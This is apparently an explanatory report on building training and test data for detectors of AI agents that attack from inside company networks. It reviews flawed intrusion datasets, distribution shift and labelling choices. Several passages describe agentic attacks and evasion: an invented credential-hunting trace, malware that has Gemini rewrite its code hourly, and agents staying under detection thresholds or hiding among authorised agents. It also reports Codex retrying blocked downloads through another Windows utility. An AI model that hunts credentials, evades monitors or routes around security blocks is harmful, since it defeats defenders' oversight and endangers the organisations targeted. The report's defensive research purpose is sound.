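# Building data to train and test detectors for AI agents attacking from inside a network

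## What a detector learns from and what an AI attacker leaves behind

Intrusion detection is the branch of computer security that deals with attackers who have already got past the outer defences. A security team collects records of activity on its machines and networks, and software called a detector searches them for signs of an intruder. A detector may be a single hand-written rule or a large statistical model. Either way, its quality depends on the examples its makers had when they built it.

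Since 2025, some intruders have been AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, running it through tools and reading the result. In an agentic attack, the agent chooses most of the steps instead of a human operator. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected such a campaign in September 2025. Agents carried out roughly 80 to 90 percent of the operation, which targeted about thirty organisations, according to a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). Few recordings of such attacks exist, so anyone building a detector for them has to create much of the data first.

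### The records a defender holds

Security teams call their records telemetry and usually sort them by source. Endpoint telemetry comes from individual machines and shows which program started, under which account, which files it opened and, at the most detailed level, which system calls (requests to the operating system) it made. Network telemetry describes connections. A packet capture keeps their full contents, while a NetFlow record keeps only a summary, such as the two addresses, the time and the amount of data. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) lists both types as inputs for AI systems that defend a network, and assumes that the logs are incomplete.

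Identity telemetry records the account, source address and authentication method for each login. Cloud telemetry records calls to a cloud provider's control interface, such as requests to read a stored file or change a permission.

A single intrusion usually leaves traces in several of these logs. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the threat intelligence and incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes agents that searched a victim's code repositories for passwords and tokens. The agents used them to enter the system where the victim kept its secrets, then took cloud access keys. A team that kept only endpoint logs would have recorded only part of this attack.

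Even on one machine, a single recorder may not be enough. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) recorded every run through five host sources because no single one supplied all the identities that the tested detectors needed. The experimenters kept a run only if no collector reported a fault and at least 95 percent of the file references resolved to an actual path. These checks matter because a detector cannot learn from an action that the recorder dropped.

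Cloud providers also copy into their logs some text chosen by whoever makes the request, such as the name of a stored object or the string that identifies the client software. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore treats telemetry as partly written by the attacker. A detector that relies on these strings depends on text the attacker can easily change.

### Three kinds of detector

A fixed rule is a condition, written by a person, that triggers an alert, such as a web server starting a command shell or a file matching the fingerprint of known malware. Its author needs a good example of the behaviour and some harmless telemetry to check how often the rule raises false alarms. Falco, one of the tools in *Self-State Attacks*, applies rules like these to system calls. Fixed rules only catch behaviour that somebody has already seen or imagined. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect such rules to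 work less well against agents, because an agent can write new code for each target and vary its methods as it goes.

A classifier learns its own condition from examples. Its developers turn each example into features, which are numbers such as the count of failed commands or the typical time between two commands, and label it as an attack or as harmless. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels as often as possible. This requires examples of both attacks and harmless activity, preferably many of each. The classifier will use any difference between the two groups, even one that is irrelevant to whether an attack occurred. If every recorded attack happened on one version of Linux and every harmless session on another, the classifier can separate them perfectly by version number without learning anything about attacks.

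An anomaly model needs no attack examples for training. It learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alert when new activity departs from it. STIDE (sequence time-delay embedding), another of the methods in *Self-State Attacks*, stores the short sequences of system calls that programs make in ordinary operation and flags sequences missing from the store. The training data must therefore be free of intrusions and cover the legitimate activity that the model will later monitor. If an intruder was present during the recording, the model learns the intruder's activity as normal. A legitimate tool that staff install the following week looks like an attack because the recording doesn't include it.

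Working systems often combine several clues. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents an open-source detector for AI agents that staff run on company machines without permission. Some of these agents are only short scripts that call a model over the internet, so the detector has no product name to search for. Instead, it reads the process table, open connections, the DNS cache, the Windows registry and the file system. It reports a finding when several weak signals point to the same software and the same remote service.

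### How an AI agent works, and what reaches the target

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and puts out text, and cannot open a connection or run a program by itself. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and feeds back the output.

In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the goal, a description of the tools and the history so far. The model returns a request, such as running a command. The harness carries it out and adds the output, often shortened, to the history. The model then uses the updated history to choose its next request. A run is one agent's attempt at one objective, from the first action to the last.

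In July 2026 Unit 42 published an account of a real run in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek worked through an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. The agent tried to exploit a published flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found one server running a vulnerable version, but the exploit needed a setting that the server lacked. The agent judged Langflow a poor target, searched for newer flaws, and compared how widely organisations used the affected software. It then moved on to n8n, where the exposed forms required logins, which stopped it. Unit 42 recovered no operator input beyond the initial task.

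A targeted company would have known almost none of this. Its logs would have held a few web requests, some of them checking a version number. Unit 42 could read the reasoning only because the agent, on a command from its operator, started a file server in the wrong directory and exposed its own session logs to the internet. Defenders are normally in the position that *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls "blind". They have the requests that arrive at the target and, if the attacker gains a shell, the commands that run there. The prompts, the model's messages and its internal state stay on the attacker's side.

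An agent's harness does leave some traces that the target can observe. Harnesses differ in how long they let a slow command run, so a request that the target deliberately leaves unanswered breaks off after a time characteristic of the harness. They also differ in whether they run several commands at once or in sequence, which produces overlapping or consecutive requests. Hermes Agent blanks out the middle of strings that look like secret keys before the model reads them, so a later attempt to log in with such a shortened key identifies the harness. These traces identify the software but not the intent behind its use. Pasquini and colleagues staged their attacks with general-purpose harnesses such as OpenCode and Claude Code, which programmers use every day for legitimate work.

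Where the harness runs also determines what a defender can record. If it runs on the attacker's computer, its calls to the model don't cross the victim's network. If the attacker plants software on the victim's machine that consults a model as it runs, those calls leave through the victim's own connection, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose using them as a signature. The ransomware attack Unit 42 describes falls between these two cases. The intruder used stolen cloud keys to run the victim's own AI services, so the calls appear in the victim's cloud logs, among the company's legitimate ones.

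### Four actors, one task

A detector inside a company network may pick up activity from four kinds of actor. A human intruder types or launches commands and reads the results. An ordinary script runs through a fixed list of steps. Attacking agents and authorised agents both choose their next step based on the last result. An authorised agent is one that an organisation or its staff run for legitimate work.

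Earlier research mostly dealt with fewer categories. Reworr and Volkov's *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), a decoy server built to attract attackers, sorted its visitors into software bots, AI agents and humans. It planted instructions that only a visitor able to understand language would follow, then used a quick response to tell AI agents from humans. It didn't need the fourth actor because a decoy, unlike a company network, has no legitimate users.

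In this invented trace, each actor looks for a database password on the same Linux server. Times are in minutes and seconds, and notes on the right show the results of failed commands.

```
HUMAN INTRUDER      account: www-data (the web server's account)
00:00    ls -la
00:21    cd /opt/billing
00:34    cat setings.py                      no such file
00:39    cat settings.py
03:12    cat .env                            permission denied
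07:48    ls /var/backups

ORDINARY SCRIPT     account: www-data
00:00.0  cat /root/.aws/credentials          permission denied
00:00.1  cat /var/www/html/wp-config.php     no such file
00:00.2  cat /home/deploy/.ssh/id_rsa        permission denied
00:00.3  cat /opt/app/.env                   no such file

ATTACKING AGENT     account: www-data
00:00    id; ls -la /opt /var/www 2>/dev/null
00:06    grep -rIl "DB_PASS" /opt /var/www 2>/dev/null | head -20
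00:13    sed -n '1,40p' /opt/billing/settings.py
00:19    cat /opt/billing/.env               permission denied
00:27    find / -name "*.env*" -readable 2>/dev/null | head
00:34    cat /var/backups/billing.env.bak

AUTHORISED AGENT    account: ops-agent
00:00    id; ls -la /opt/billing
00:07    grep -rIl "DB_PASS" /opt/billing 2>/dev/null | head -20
00:13    sed -n '1,40p' /opt/billing/settings.py
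00:20    cat /opt/billing/.env               permission denied
         (stops and asks a member of staff for access)
```

The script is easy to identify because it doesn't adapt when a command fails and would send the same list of commands to every server. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) notes that bot detection has traditionally looked for this kind of rigidity, such as fixed intervals and exact repetition. The human is recognizable by a typing error and long pauses, although a careful intruder with prepared commands would show neither.

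The two agents are hard to tell apart from their commands. They behave almost identically up to the refusal, and a different authorised agent might also have looked for a readable copy of the file. Most of the evidence that distinguishes them is outside the command text: the account, the program that started the session, and whether anyone had asked for the work. A dataset that keeps the commands but discards the identity records loses much of this evidence.

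The steady rhythm in the invented agent traces is also not an established signature, though it is plausible. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues print in full, the agent sent seven pieces of text to a decoy service at intervals of three to nine seconds. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) built four features for web browser sessions on the same intuition, that agents pause, think and then act in a burst. When the researchers removed features step by step to find the smallest useful set, all four dropped out and the detector caught as many agents as before. This result does not settle the matter for intrusions, because it comes from browser sessions rather than shell sessions. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) treats as an open question whether agents on the web show observable patterns distinct from those of humans and older bots.

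### Labels, training sets and test sets

A label is the correct answer attached to an example, such as "attack" or "harmless". The training set is the examples a detector learns from. The test set is a separate group of examples that the detector's makers hold back and use only to measure it. A detector can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so only the test set gives evidence about how it handles new cases, and only cases that resemble those in the test set. *Self-State Attacks* used 176 clean runs for training and 60 for testing, and drew the two groups from different scenarios so that no situation appeared in both.

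A detector can make two kinds of error. A missed attack is one that raises no alert, and a false positive is an alert on something harmless. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert. Suppose a test set holds 20 attacks and 1,000 harmless sessions, and the detector raises alerts on 15 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless sessions. It has missed a quarter of the attacks, and its false-positive rate is 1 percent. Even at that rate, false alerts can far outnumber attacks if the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks, is very low. If a company has one attack in every 100,000 sessions, the detector will produce about a thousand false alerts for each attack.

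What counts as an error depends on what the labels mark. An alert on the authorised agent in the trace above is correct if the labels mark AI agents, but a false positive if they mark attacks.

A detector may miss an attack because it overlooked the evidence or because the logs never recorded it. More training examples help only with the first problem. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate intrusions, separates the two by presenting the same incidents under seven logging conditions and checking what an investigator could prove from each set of records.

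### Why examples are scarce

According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI systems could barely complete apprentice-level security tasks in 2023. By April 2026 it had seen two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, though against small and weakly defended networks. Defenders have years of incident records on human intruders, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues find only limited data on what an AI agent's operation looks like at the network and endpoint level.

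Victims seldom publish logs, because raw telemetry contains account names, internal addresses and sometimes customer data, and it shows outsiders where the defences failed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues name privacy, law and weak incentives to take part as the obstacles to sharing. The public usually gets only a summary. Unit 42's account of the ransomware attack outlines the ten hours and includes a table of techniques, which is useful for writing rules, but it contains no log lines to train a classifier on.

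The examples that do exist also become outdated quickly, because a new model or a new version of a harness can change the traces an agent leaves. Pasquini and colleagues developed their method on 15 models and four harnesses that were current in 2026. Their first small deployment on the internet soon recorded an attack by DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which they had used in development.

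## What goes wrong when the training data holds only human-driven attacks

For more than 25 years, researchers have developed and compared intrusion detectors on a small number of public datasets. In some of these datasets, people carried out the attacks by hand, and in others they started a tool and let it run. None of the datasets described below contains an attack by an AI agent. A detector trained on them learns how people and their tools attack, but an AI agent may behave like neither.

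### Who or what carried out the recorded attacks

The oldest of these datasets dates from 1998, when MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the traffic of an air force base for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and launched automated attacks into it. The organisers of a data-mining contest turned the recording into a table of connections, known as KDD99. *Combinatorial Optimization based Feature Selection Method* (2019) reports that Tavallaee and colleagues later found many duplicate records in that table, as well as records that were too easy to classify. Duplicates are a problem because a detector can memorise a record in the training set and then correctly classify its copy in the test set.

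UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales, took its attacks from a commercial traffic generator. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded CICIDS2017 over five days on a network built for the purpose. The attacks in CICIDS2017 came mostly from off-the-shelf tools, with some from Python scripts that the institute's researchers wrote, according to *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021). The dataset's harmless traffic came from programs trained to imitate real users.

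DARPA's Transparent Computing programme recorded activity inside machines instead of network traffic. Its data form a provenance graph, which links each process to the processes it started, the files it read and the connections it opened. *Xanthus* (2020) describes a two-week exercise in 2018 in which red teams (security testers who play the attacker) broke into machines while scripts produced harmless background activity such as logins. *Xanthus* also reports an unsuccessful request to DARPA for those scripts, so outsiders can't easily judge how realistic the background was. DARPA released the 2018 recordings as Engagement 3, or E3, and a further round in 2019 as E5. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) describes one part of E3, which covers a single Ubuntu 12.04 machine attacked through a Firefox flaw and phishing emails.

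OpTC, from another DARPA programme, covers many more machines. *Kairos* (2023) describes it as seven days of harmless activity on 500 Windows machines, plus three days in which an intrusion campaign ran alongside ordinary work. A red team carried out that campaign too.

### Faults in the labels and the design

Engelen and colleagues examined CICIDS2017 by hand and found that the software used to build it had split many connections in two. Each record in the dataset is a flow, which is meant to summarize one network connection. A TCP connection ends when both sides have signalled that they are finished, but the software closed the flow at the first signal. It then recorded the few remaining packets as a separate flow with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9 percent of the dataset.

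Separately, many flows labeled as attacks carried no attack. The institute had applied the label to any flow between an attacker's and a victim's address during a given time window, without checking its contents. When Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and kept only those in which the attacker sent data, one class of web attack shrank from 652 flows to 27. The "Bot" class, which is traffic from infected machines to the server that controlled them, fell from 1,956 flows to 738 because the server had refused two out of three connections.

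A classifier trained on the original data identified bot traffic by the packet that resets a refused connection, which doesn't indicate whether a machine is infected. On the repaired data, its F1 score for bot traffic, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.60 to 0.99. Its overall accuracy hid the fault, staying at 0.99 before and after the repair because harmless flows dominate the dataset.

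*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* also reports packets out of order, duplicated packets and attacks that the institute had carried out but never labelled. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the review to the institute's 2018 follow-up dataset. Even the repaired version of CICIDS2017 differs from what a company's own equipment would record. Standard flow meters split a long-lasting connection into several records at fixed intervals, but the software behind CICIDS2017 does not, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). A classifier that learned from the duration of flows would therefore encounter different durations in use, even if attackers had not changed.

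Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven widely cited network datasets in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* and found six recurring design faults. According to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), these include wrong labels, unclear ground truth, too little variety in the features and variety that the datasets' makers added artificially.

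A more basic problem with the DARPA recordings is that they came with written accounts of the attacks but no labels, as *ORCHID* (2024) notes, so each research group had to decide which processes and files counted as malicious. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) measured how much depends on that decision by scoring the same saved output from a detector called MAGIC against two published sets of labels. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.944 with one set and below 0.001 with the other.

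Moon and colleagues also examined a detector called ThreaTrace, which raised 994 alarms on one E3 machine. Only seven were for items that ThreaTrace's own labels marked as malicious. Its reported precision was still 0.938, because the scoring counted an alarm as correct if it fell within two steps of a labelled item in the graph. Moon and colleagues don't claim to know which labels are right. Their result means that a high published score on this data may be a poor guide to the alarms a security team would receive.

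A simple baseline also casts doubt on the detectors. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) built an allowlist of every program name and path seen in training and treated anything else as suspicious. On four E3 datasets, this list matched or beat their selected trained models on key measures. A detector can therefore score well on those measures largely by noticing unfamiliar names. The list would raise no alarm over an agent that used only `grep`, `sed` and `find`, like the one in the invented trace above.

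### New benchmarks on old recordings

Researchers still use this data to evaluate the newest models. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well language models find intrusions in system logs. It uses data from E3, E5 and a set of simulated attacks called NodLink. The nine models tested include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

A day of raw logs is too long for a language model to read, so Sun and colleagues located each attack in DARPA's written account, cut out that stretch of the log, and added a harmless stretch of equal length before and after it. They labelled only what the account names, which is stricter than ThreaTrace's two-step scoring. In one resulting set, 0.004 percent of events were malicious.

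Results varied widely even within E3. Sun and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The nine models averaged 0.879 on E3's Trace set and 0.229 on its Theia set. False alarms increased on the noisier E5 data. For example, GPT-4.1's false-positive rate on recordings from the Cadets system rose from 0.02 percent in E3 to 0.543 percent in E5. These figures probably overstate how well the models would do in real use, because the benchmark gives the model a window known to contain an attack. They also measure how well models from 2025 and 2026 recognise attacks by red teams from 2018 and 2019, and give no information about agentic attacks.

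Network researchers have the same habit. *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (2026) draws its questions for language models from CICIDS2017, which *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) calls one of the most used datasets in the field. The second paper uses the repaired version of the dataset but leaves out the "Infiltration" class, in which the attacker operates from a machine inside the network. This class is the closest to the intrusions this report covers. It contained 36 flows in the original release and 32 after the repairs, compared with more than 158,000 for a single kind of denial-of-service attack.

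### Three kinds of distribution shift

Better labels would not make the old attackers resemble AI agents. The general name for a difference between training data and the data a detector meets in use is distribution shift. Let x stand for the features of a session and y for its correct label. The training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), and the data in use follow another, Q(x, y). Each can be factored in two ways:

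```
P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x)  =  P(x | y) · P(y)
```

Statisticians distinguish three cases by which factor changes.

**The inputs change.** In covariate shift, P(x) differs from Q(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. A human intruder can attend to only a few sessions at once, whereas a group of agents could search forty machines in parallel. One account hunting for passwords on forty machines is a sign of attack whoever controls it, but the training data contain no such session, so the classifier has to extrapolate.

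Freshly written code has a similar effect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in 2025 Google's threat intelligence group documented PROMPTFLUX, malware containing an instruction for the Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. A rule that compares files with the fingerprints of known malware finds no match for a file that did not exist an hour ago. An allowlist like that of Guerra and colleagues might do better, since it flags new files under new names. But if the agent passes its code straight to the installed Python interpreter, the log may contain only a familiar program name.

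**The mix of classes changes.** In label shift, P(y) differs from Q(y), but P(x | y) is constant, so each class looks the same as before. Suppose a pattern is 200 times as common in attacks as in harmless sessions, and the training set holds equal numbers of both. The odds that a session with this pattern is an attack are then 200 to 1. If the company has one attack per 10,000 harmless sessions, the odds are 200 to 10,000, or 1 to 50. The detector still recognises the pattern as well as before, but it greatly overstates the probability of an attack.

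When both mixes are known, the standard correction multiplies the score for each class by Q(y)/P(y) and rescales. This fails when the classes are the four actors from the previous section, because the old data has no examples of attacking agents or authorised agents, and reweighting cannot supply them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) cites a wider problem that Sommer and Paxson raised years ago. Most machine learning assumes a closed world, in which every case in use belongs to a class that was present in training, but anomaly-based intrusion detection does not fit that assumption.

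**The meaning of a pattern changes.** In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. Repeated failures followed by a switch to another tool once suggested an intruder at a keyboard. In July 2026 the security company Sophos published a case in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced the same pattern while trying to install Python. Codex tried to download the installer with `certutil`, a Windows utility that attackers often misuse for downloads, and a Sophos rule blocked it. Codex repeated the attempt with variations, then switched to a second utility, `bitsadmin`, which another rule blocked.

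Time of day may be becoming a less useful sign of an attack in the same way. Activity on an administrator's account at three in the morning was once a reasonable hint of a stolen password, but it is a weaker hint if the administrator left an agent running overnight.

As with the two agents in the invented trace, the commands alone may not distinguish the Codex session from a break-in. If x also records the parent process and who started it, a detector can tell them apart, at least until an attacker takes over a company's own Codex installation. Some concept shift therefore comes from information missing from the records, and the way to fix it is to log more instead of collecting more attacks.

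### Shortcuts, and the example of speed

Distribution shift most harms a classifier that has relied on a shortcut, an irrelevant difference between the training classes such as the Linux version in the earlier example. The old datasets contain many shortcuts. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) identifies some in CICIDS2017 and attributes them to the low diversity of traffic that researchers produce by hand. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) also found shortcuts in a modern dataset of connected devices, where labels were tied to addresses and recording times.

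Speed is the most tempting shortcut for detecting AI agents. What a classifier learns from it depends on whether people or software produced the attacks and the harmless activity in the training data. In CICIDS2017, tools did most of the attacking and the harmless traffic imitated people, so a classifier could learn that machine-like regularity means an attack. In the Transparent Computing data, people attacked while scripts supplied the background activity, so it could learn that such regularity means harmless activity.

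In an invented example, a detector uses a single feature, the typical time between two commands. Its training set contains tool-driven attacks with gaps below one second and staff sessions with gaps above ten seconds. Any cut-off between one and ten seconds separates them perfectly, and training happens to choose four seconds.

| Session in use | Typical gap | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---:|---|---|
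| Attack tool of the old kind | 0.2 s | attack | yes |
| Nightly backup script | 0.1 s | attack | no |
| Agent attacking at full speed | 6 s | harmless | no |
| Agent told to wait between commands | 300 s | harmless | no |

The classifier flags the backup script every night and misses both agents. The faster agent's six-second gap falls in a range where the training set had no sessions, so whether the classifier catches it depends on where the training procedure happened to put the cut-off. With a cut-off of eight seconds, the classifier would have caught it by luck. A test set drawn from the same recordings would not reveal these errors, because it too would contain only fast attacks and slow staff, and the classifier would score 100 percent.

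Real detectors use more features, but they can fail in the same two ways. *Detecting Shadow AI*, for example, paired agents with harmless "twins", programs that behaved the same way but contacted a different remote service. It reports that rules based on behaviour could not separate an agent from its twin. The rules also missed an agent whose model ran locally, because it made no encrypted web connection, and one that controlled a browser instead of a command shell. With 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads, the experiment is too small to rank detectors but large enough to show how each one fails. The identity of the remote service, a more direct sign of an agent, did help, but that clue is missing when an attacker runs the harness on its own computer.

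Detectors may also learn to use volume as a shortcut, because ransomware often produces a burst of activity as it works through a machine's files. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that its research prototype, which was directed by a language model, lacked the usual signs of bulk activity. A detector that had learned to equate ransomware with bulk activity would have had little evidence to detect it by. This result comes from one laboratory prototype, though, and criminals may have no reason to limit their activity in the same way.

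### Do existing detections carry over?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues (May 2026) expect the signatures of attacking agents to be harder to establish and shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks. They argue that defenders derive signatures from repeated behaviour, and that human groups repeat themselves because they reuse code and settle into habits. An agent that keeps varying its methods gives defenders less repetition. It could also keep each action below an anomaly model's detection threshold, or hide among authorised agents that do similar work. Any pattern that defenders do find may last only until the next change of model or harness.

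Mittelsteadt and colleagues present this as a forecast, and they acknowledge early research that found some detectable signatures. The timing differences between harnesses that Pasquini and colleagues exploit are further evidence that agents have their own habits. But those habits come from the software, which an attacker can replace.

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, took a more reassuring view in July 2026. Its researchers studied the published account of that month's intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in which an AI agent driven by OpenAI models carried out about 17,600 actions. They matched several stages of the intrusion to rules that Elastic's customers could already switch on. One group of rules flags a data-processing program that suddenly starts a command shell or a download tool. Others flag access to stored credentials and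 connections to unusual destinations. Elastic reasons that an agent may choose its steps in a new way but still has to steal credentials and move between machines, so rules aimed at those outcomes can work whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

That is a good argument for outcome rules, but the mapping is weak evidence that they would have worked. Elastic's researchers chose the rules after they knew what the agent had done, and a large enough rule library will contain something that matches almost any intrusion in hindsight. They worked from public descriptions rather than replaying Hugging Face's own logs, so they could not tell whether the rules would have fired in time or how many false alarms would have come with them. Elastic does not claim complete coverage, and it excludes harnesses built to evade its rules. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since the post is also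 a guide to enabling its products.

By September 2026 Splunk, another monitoring vendor, was making a broader claim. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, Sharad writes that there is "no new discipline to invent". Security teams already know how to choose features, establish what is normal for each user or program, and flag departures from it, and he thinks they can treat an agent as one more kind of insider. He sees getting records of what agents do as the harder task. But he concedes that agents may fit neither the baselines for people nor those for automation. Using the baselines for people would cause a flood of false alarms, and using those for automation could hide a real anomaly. This concession covers much of what Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry about. Sharad's post also advertises three sessions at Splunk's own conference, the last of which ends with a Splunk product catching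 a simulated attack.

Security vendors have a commercial interest in how agentic attacks are detected, but they don't all reach the same conclusion. LimaCharlie, which sells security infrastructure, warns that most current detections were not built to identify agentic attacks, and offers rules based on speed as an example. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) argues that agents are easier to catch than people because they try every resource within reach at machine speed. Tracebit sells decoy resources, which work best against that behaviour. The argument would be weaker if an operator told the agent to go slowly and touch few resources.

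The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different detectors. Mittelsteadt and colleagues are mainly concerned with fingerprints and behavioural profiles, which depend on how an attacker works, while Elastic's argument is about outcomes that nearly every attacker needs. Both could be right. They do conflict over whether those outcomes will still be suspicious once authorised agents routinely read credentials and start shells. Neither side has offered data on how many false alarms this would cause.

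Searches of the research literature found no study that trains a detector on human-driven attacks and then tests it on agentic attacks in the same network. Even recordings of ordinary agents are new. *ANT* (2026), which covers 3,114 agent sessions, describes itself as the first dataset of network traffic from the machines on which agents run. It can't show whether a detector trained on human-driven attacks would catch an attacking agent, because it records traffic at the agent's machine, while a victim sees only the traffic that reaches its own network.

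To tell whether a detector misses agentic attacks because of its training data or because of what the logs record, a study would need human red teams and AI agents to pursue the same objectives on the same machines, with the same recorders running. The researchers would train one detector on the human runs and another on the agent runs, then test both on new runs of each kind. They would have to set all alarm thresholds in advance, at the same false-positive rate. Suppose the human-trained detector catches 80 percent of new human attacks and 40 percent of agentic ones. If the agent-trained detector catches 80 percent of the agentic attacks, the logs contained the evidence and the human-only training data caused the misses. If it also catches only 40 percent, more examples of the same kind may not help, and the defender probably needs different records.

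The harmless activity in the test matters as much as the attacks. It would have to include backup scripts, administrators and authorised agents, with a separate false-positive rate for each, because an average could look low even if the detector flagged every coding agent in the company. Some attacking agents should run at full speed and others under instructions to go slowly. The study should also record when the first alert came, because an alert that arrives after the agent has copied the data still counts as a detection but is of little use to the victim.

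## Choosing the labels, the unit of an example and the number of attacks

A team should write a specification before it records anything, whether it wants to run that comparison or only train a detector. The specification defines the labels, what counts as one example, the fields in every record and the number of attacks to collect. The team can fix some mistakes later, for example by relabeling old recordings, but it can't recover a command's parent process if nobody logged it.

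### Turning six questions into labels

Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six basic questions that a detection strategy should answer. This table pairs each question with a field that could store the answer.

| Question | Field | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Is the activity agentic or human-directed? | controller | human, script, agent, unknown |
| Is the agent within its authorised boundaries? | authority | within, outside, unknown |
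| Is its behaviour malicious? | malicious | yes, no, unknown |
| What techniques, models and components does the attack use? | technique, model, harness | catalogue codes, names and versions |
| Is this an isolated incident or part of a campaign? | campaign | an identifier that related intrusions share |
| Who is responsible, and under whose authority does the agent act? | principal | a person or organisation, or unknown |

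A detector needs only the malice label to raise an alert. The other fields help a security team decide how to respond and let the detector's makers break down its results by type of attacker.

The controller field includes "script" because a nightly backup job is controlled by neither an agent nor a person at a keyboard. The field also needs a rule for mixed control, since a person may set the goal and approve each stage while a model picks the commands. If "agent" means that the agent chose most of the steps, the specification has to define a step.

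Someone with access to the attacker's harness can check whether a model is choosing the commands, but the victim of a remote attack usually can't. A labeller should therefore enter "agent" only on outside evidence, such as the team's own records of attacks it staged or session logs that the attacker left exposed, and otherwise enter "unknown". If labellers guessed from the rhythm of the commands, the detector would learn their idea of an agent, and it could score well on a test set labelled the same way even if that idea was wrong.

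The authority field also needs outside evidence because, as *Detecting Shadow AI* argues, whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy, not on behaviour. The labeller has to look for a work ticket, a list of approved agents or the person who made the request.

### Why "agent" and "malicious" need separate labels

The controller and malicious fields vary independently, so a dataset can contain four kinds of session.

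| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | An agent searching a server for passwords on an intruder's behalf | A coding agent installing Python for a member of staff |
| Human or script | An intruder at a keyboard, or a script that steals keys | An administrator at work, or a nightly backup |

A team can accidentally build a dataset in which the two labels always match. Suppose it stages 100 attacks with AI agents and takes its harmless sessions from staff logs that predate the company's first agent. A session in this dataset is an attack exactly when an agent runs it, so a classifier that recognises agents will score exactly as well as one that recognises attacks, and the team can't tell from the data which one it has built. A classifier that recognises agents will raise an alert on every coding agent in the company and may ignore a human intruder. The team needs examples of both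 attacks and harmless sessions from both agents and humans, preferably on the same machines, so that a classifier can't identify attacks just by recognising the controller or the machine.

Leaving out the controller field can also hide a detector's failure to catch agents. Suppose a test set contains 90 human-driven attacks and 10 agentic ones, all labelled only as malicious. A detector that catches all the human-driven attacks and none of the agentic ones will have caught 90 percent of the total, and its makers can't tell from the labels that the 10 it missed are the kind they built it to catch.

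Neither label shows whether an agent was authorized. An agent that an employee runs without approval may be harmless, while an approved agent that an attacker has taken over is malicious even though its account and software are legitimate. The network's owner has permitted staged attacks, but a detector should still learn to treat them as attacks. The simplest solution is to label them "malicious: yes" and record in a separate field that they were staged.

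### Event, session or intrusion

An event is a single entry in a log, such as a process start, a login or a network connection. A session groups the events that belong to one login or one tree of processes. An intrusion is everything an attacker did toward one objective, across all machines and accounts. In a staged attack with one agent, an intrusion corresponds to one run.

Events are plentiful, and a detector that classifies them individually can raise an alert within seconds. But most events in an intrusion look harmless on their own. In the invented trace, the attacking agent and the authorised agent both ran `id` and then printed the first 40 lines of the same settings file. If the team labels every event in an intrusion as malicious, these commands appear in the training set with both labels, and a classifier that sees only the command can at best learn how often each label occurred.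 Labelling only the decisive events avoids this, but someone has to choose them, and the disputes over the DARPA data show how much a detector's score can depend on that choice.

Sessions preserve the order of events, so a detector can learn from how an intruder reacts to a refusal. Dividing activity into sessions requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. If a session closes after 10 minutes of inactivity, an agent that waits 15 minutes between commands produces a series of one-command sessions. If each login starts a new session, an agent that opens a new connection for each command produces the same result, which is one reason to record each process's parent as well.

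Victims care about the whole intrusion, but defenders usually learn its extent only after an investigation, so it is a good unit for counting but a poor one for live alerts. Suppose an intrusion consists of 1,000 events in 20 sessions, and a detector flags 30 of those events in four sessions. It has caught 3 percent of the events, 20 percent of the sessions and 100 percent of the intrusions. All three figures are correct, so a published detection rate means little without its unit.

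Harmless activity has no counterpart to an intrusion. False positives need another unit, such as the session or one machine's activity over a day.

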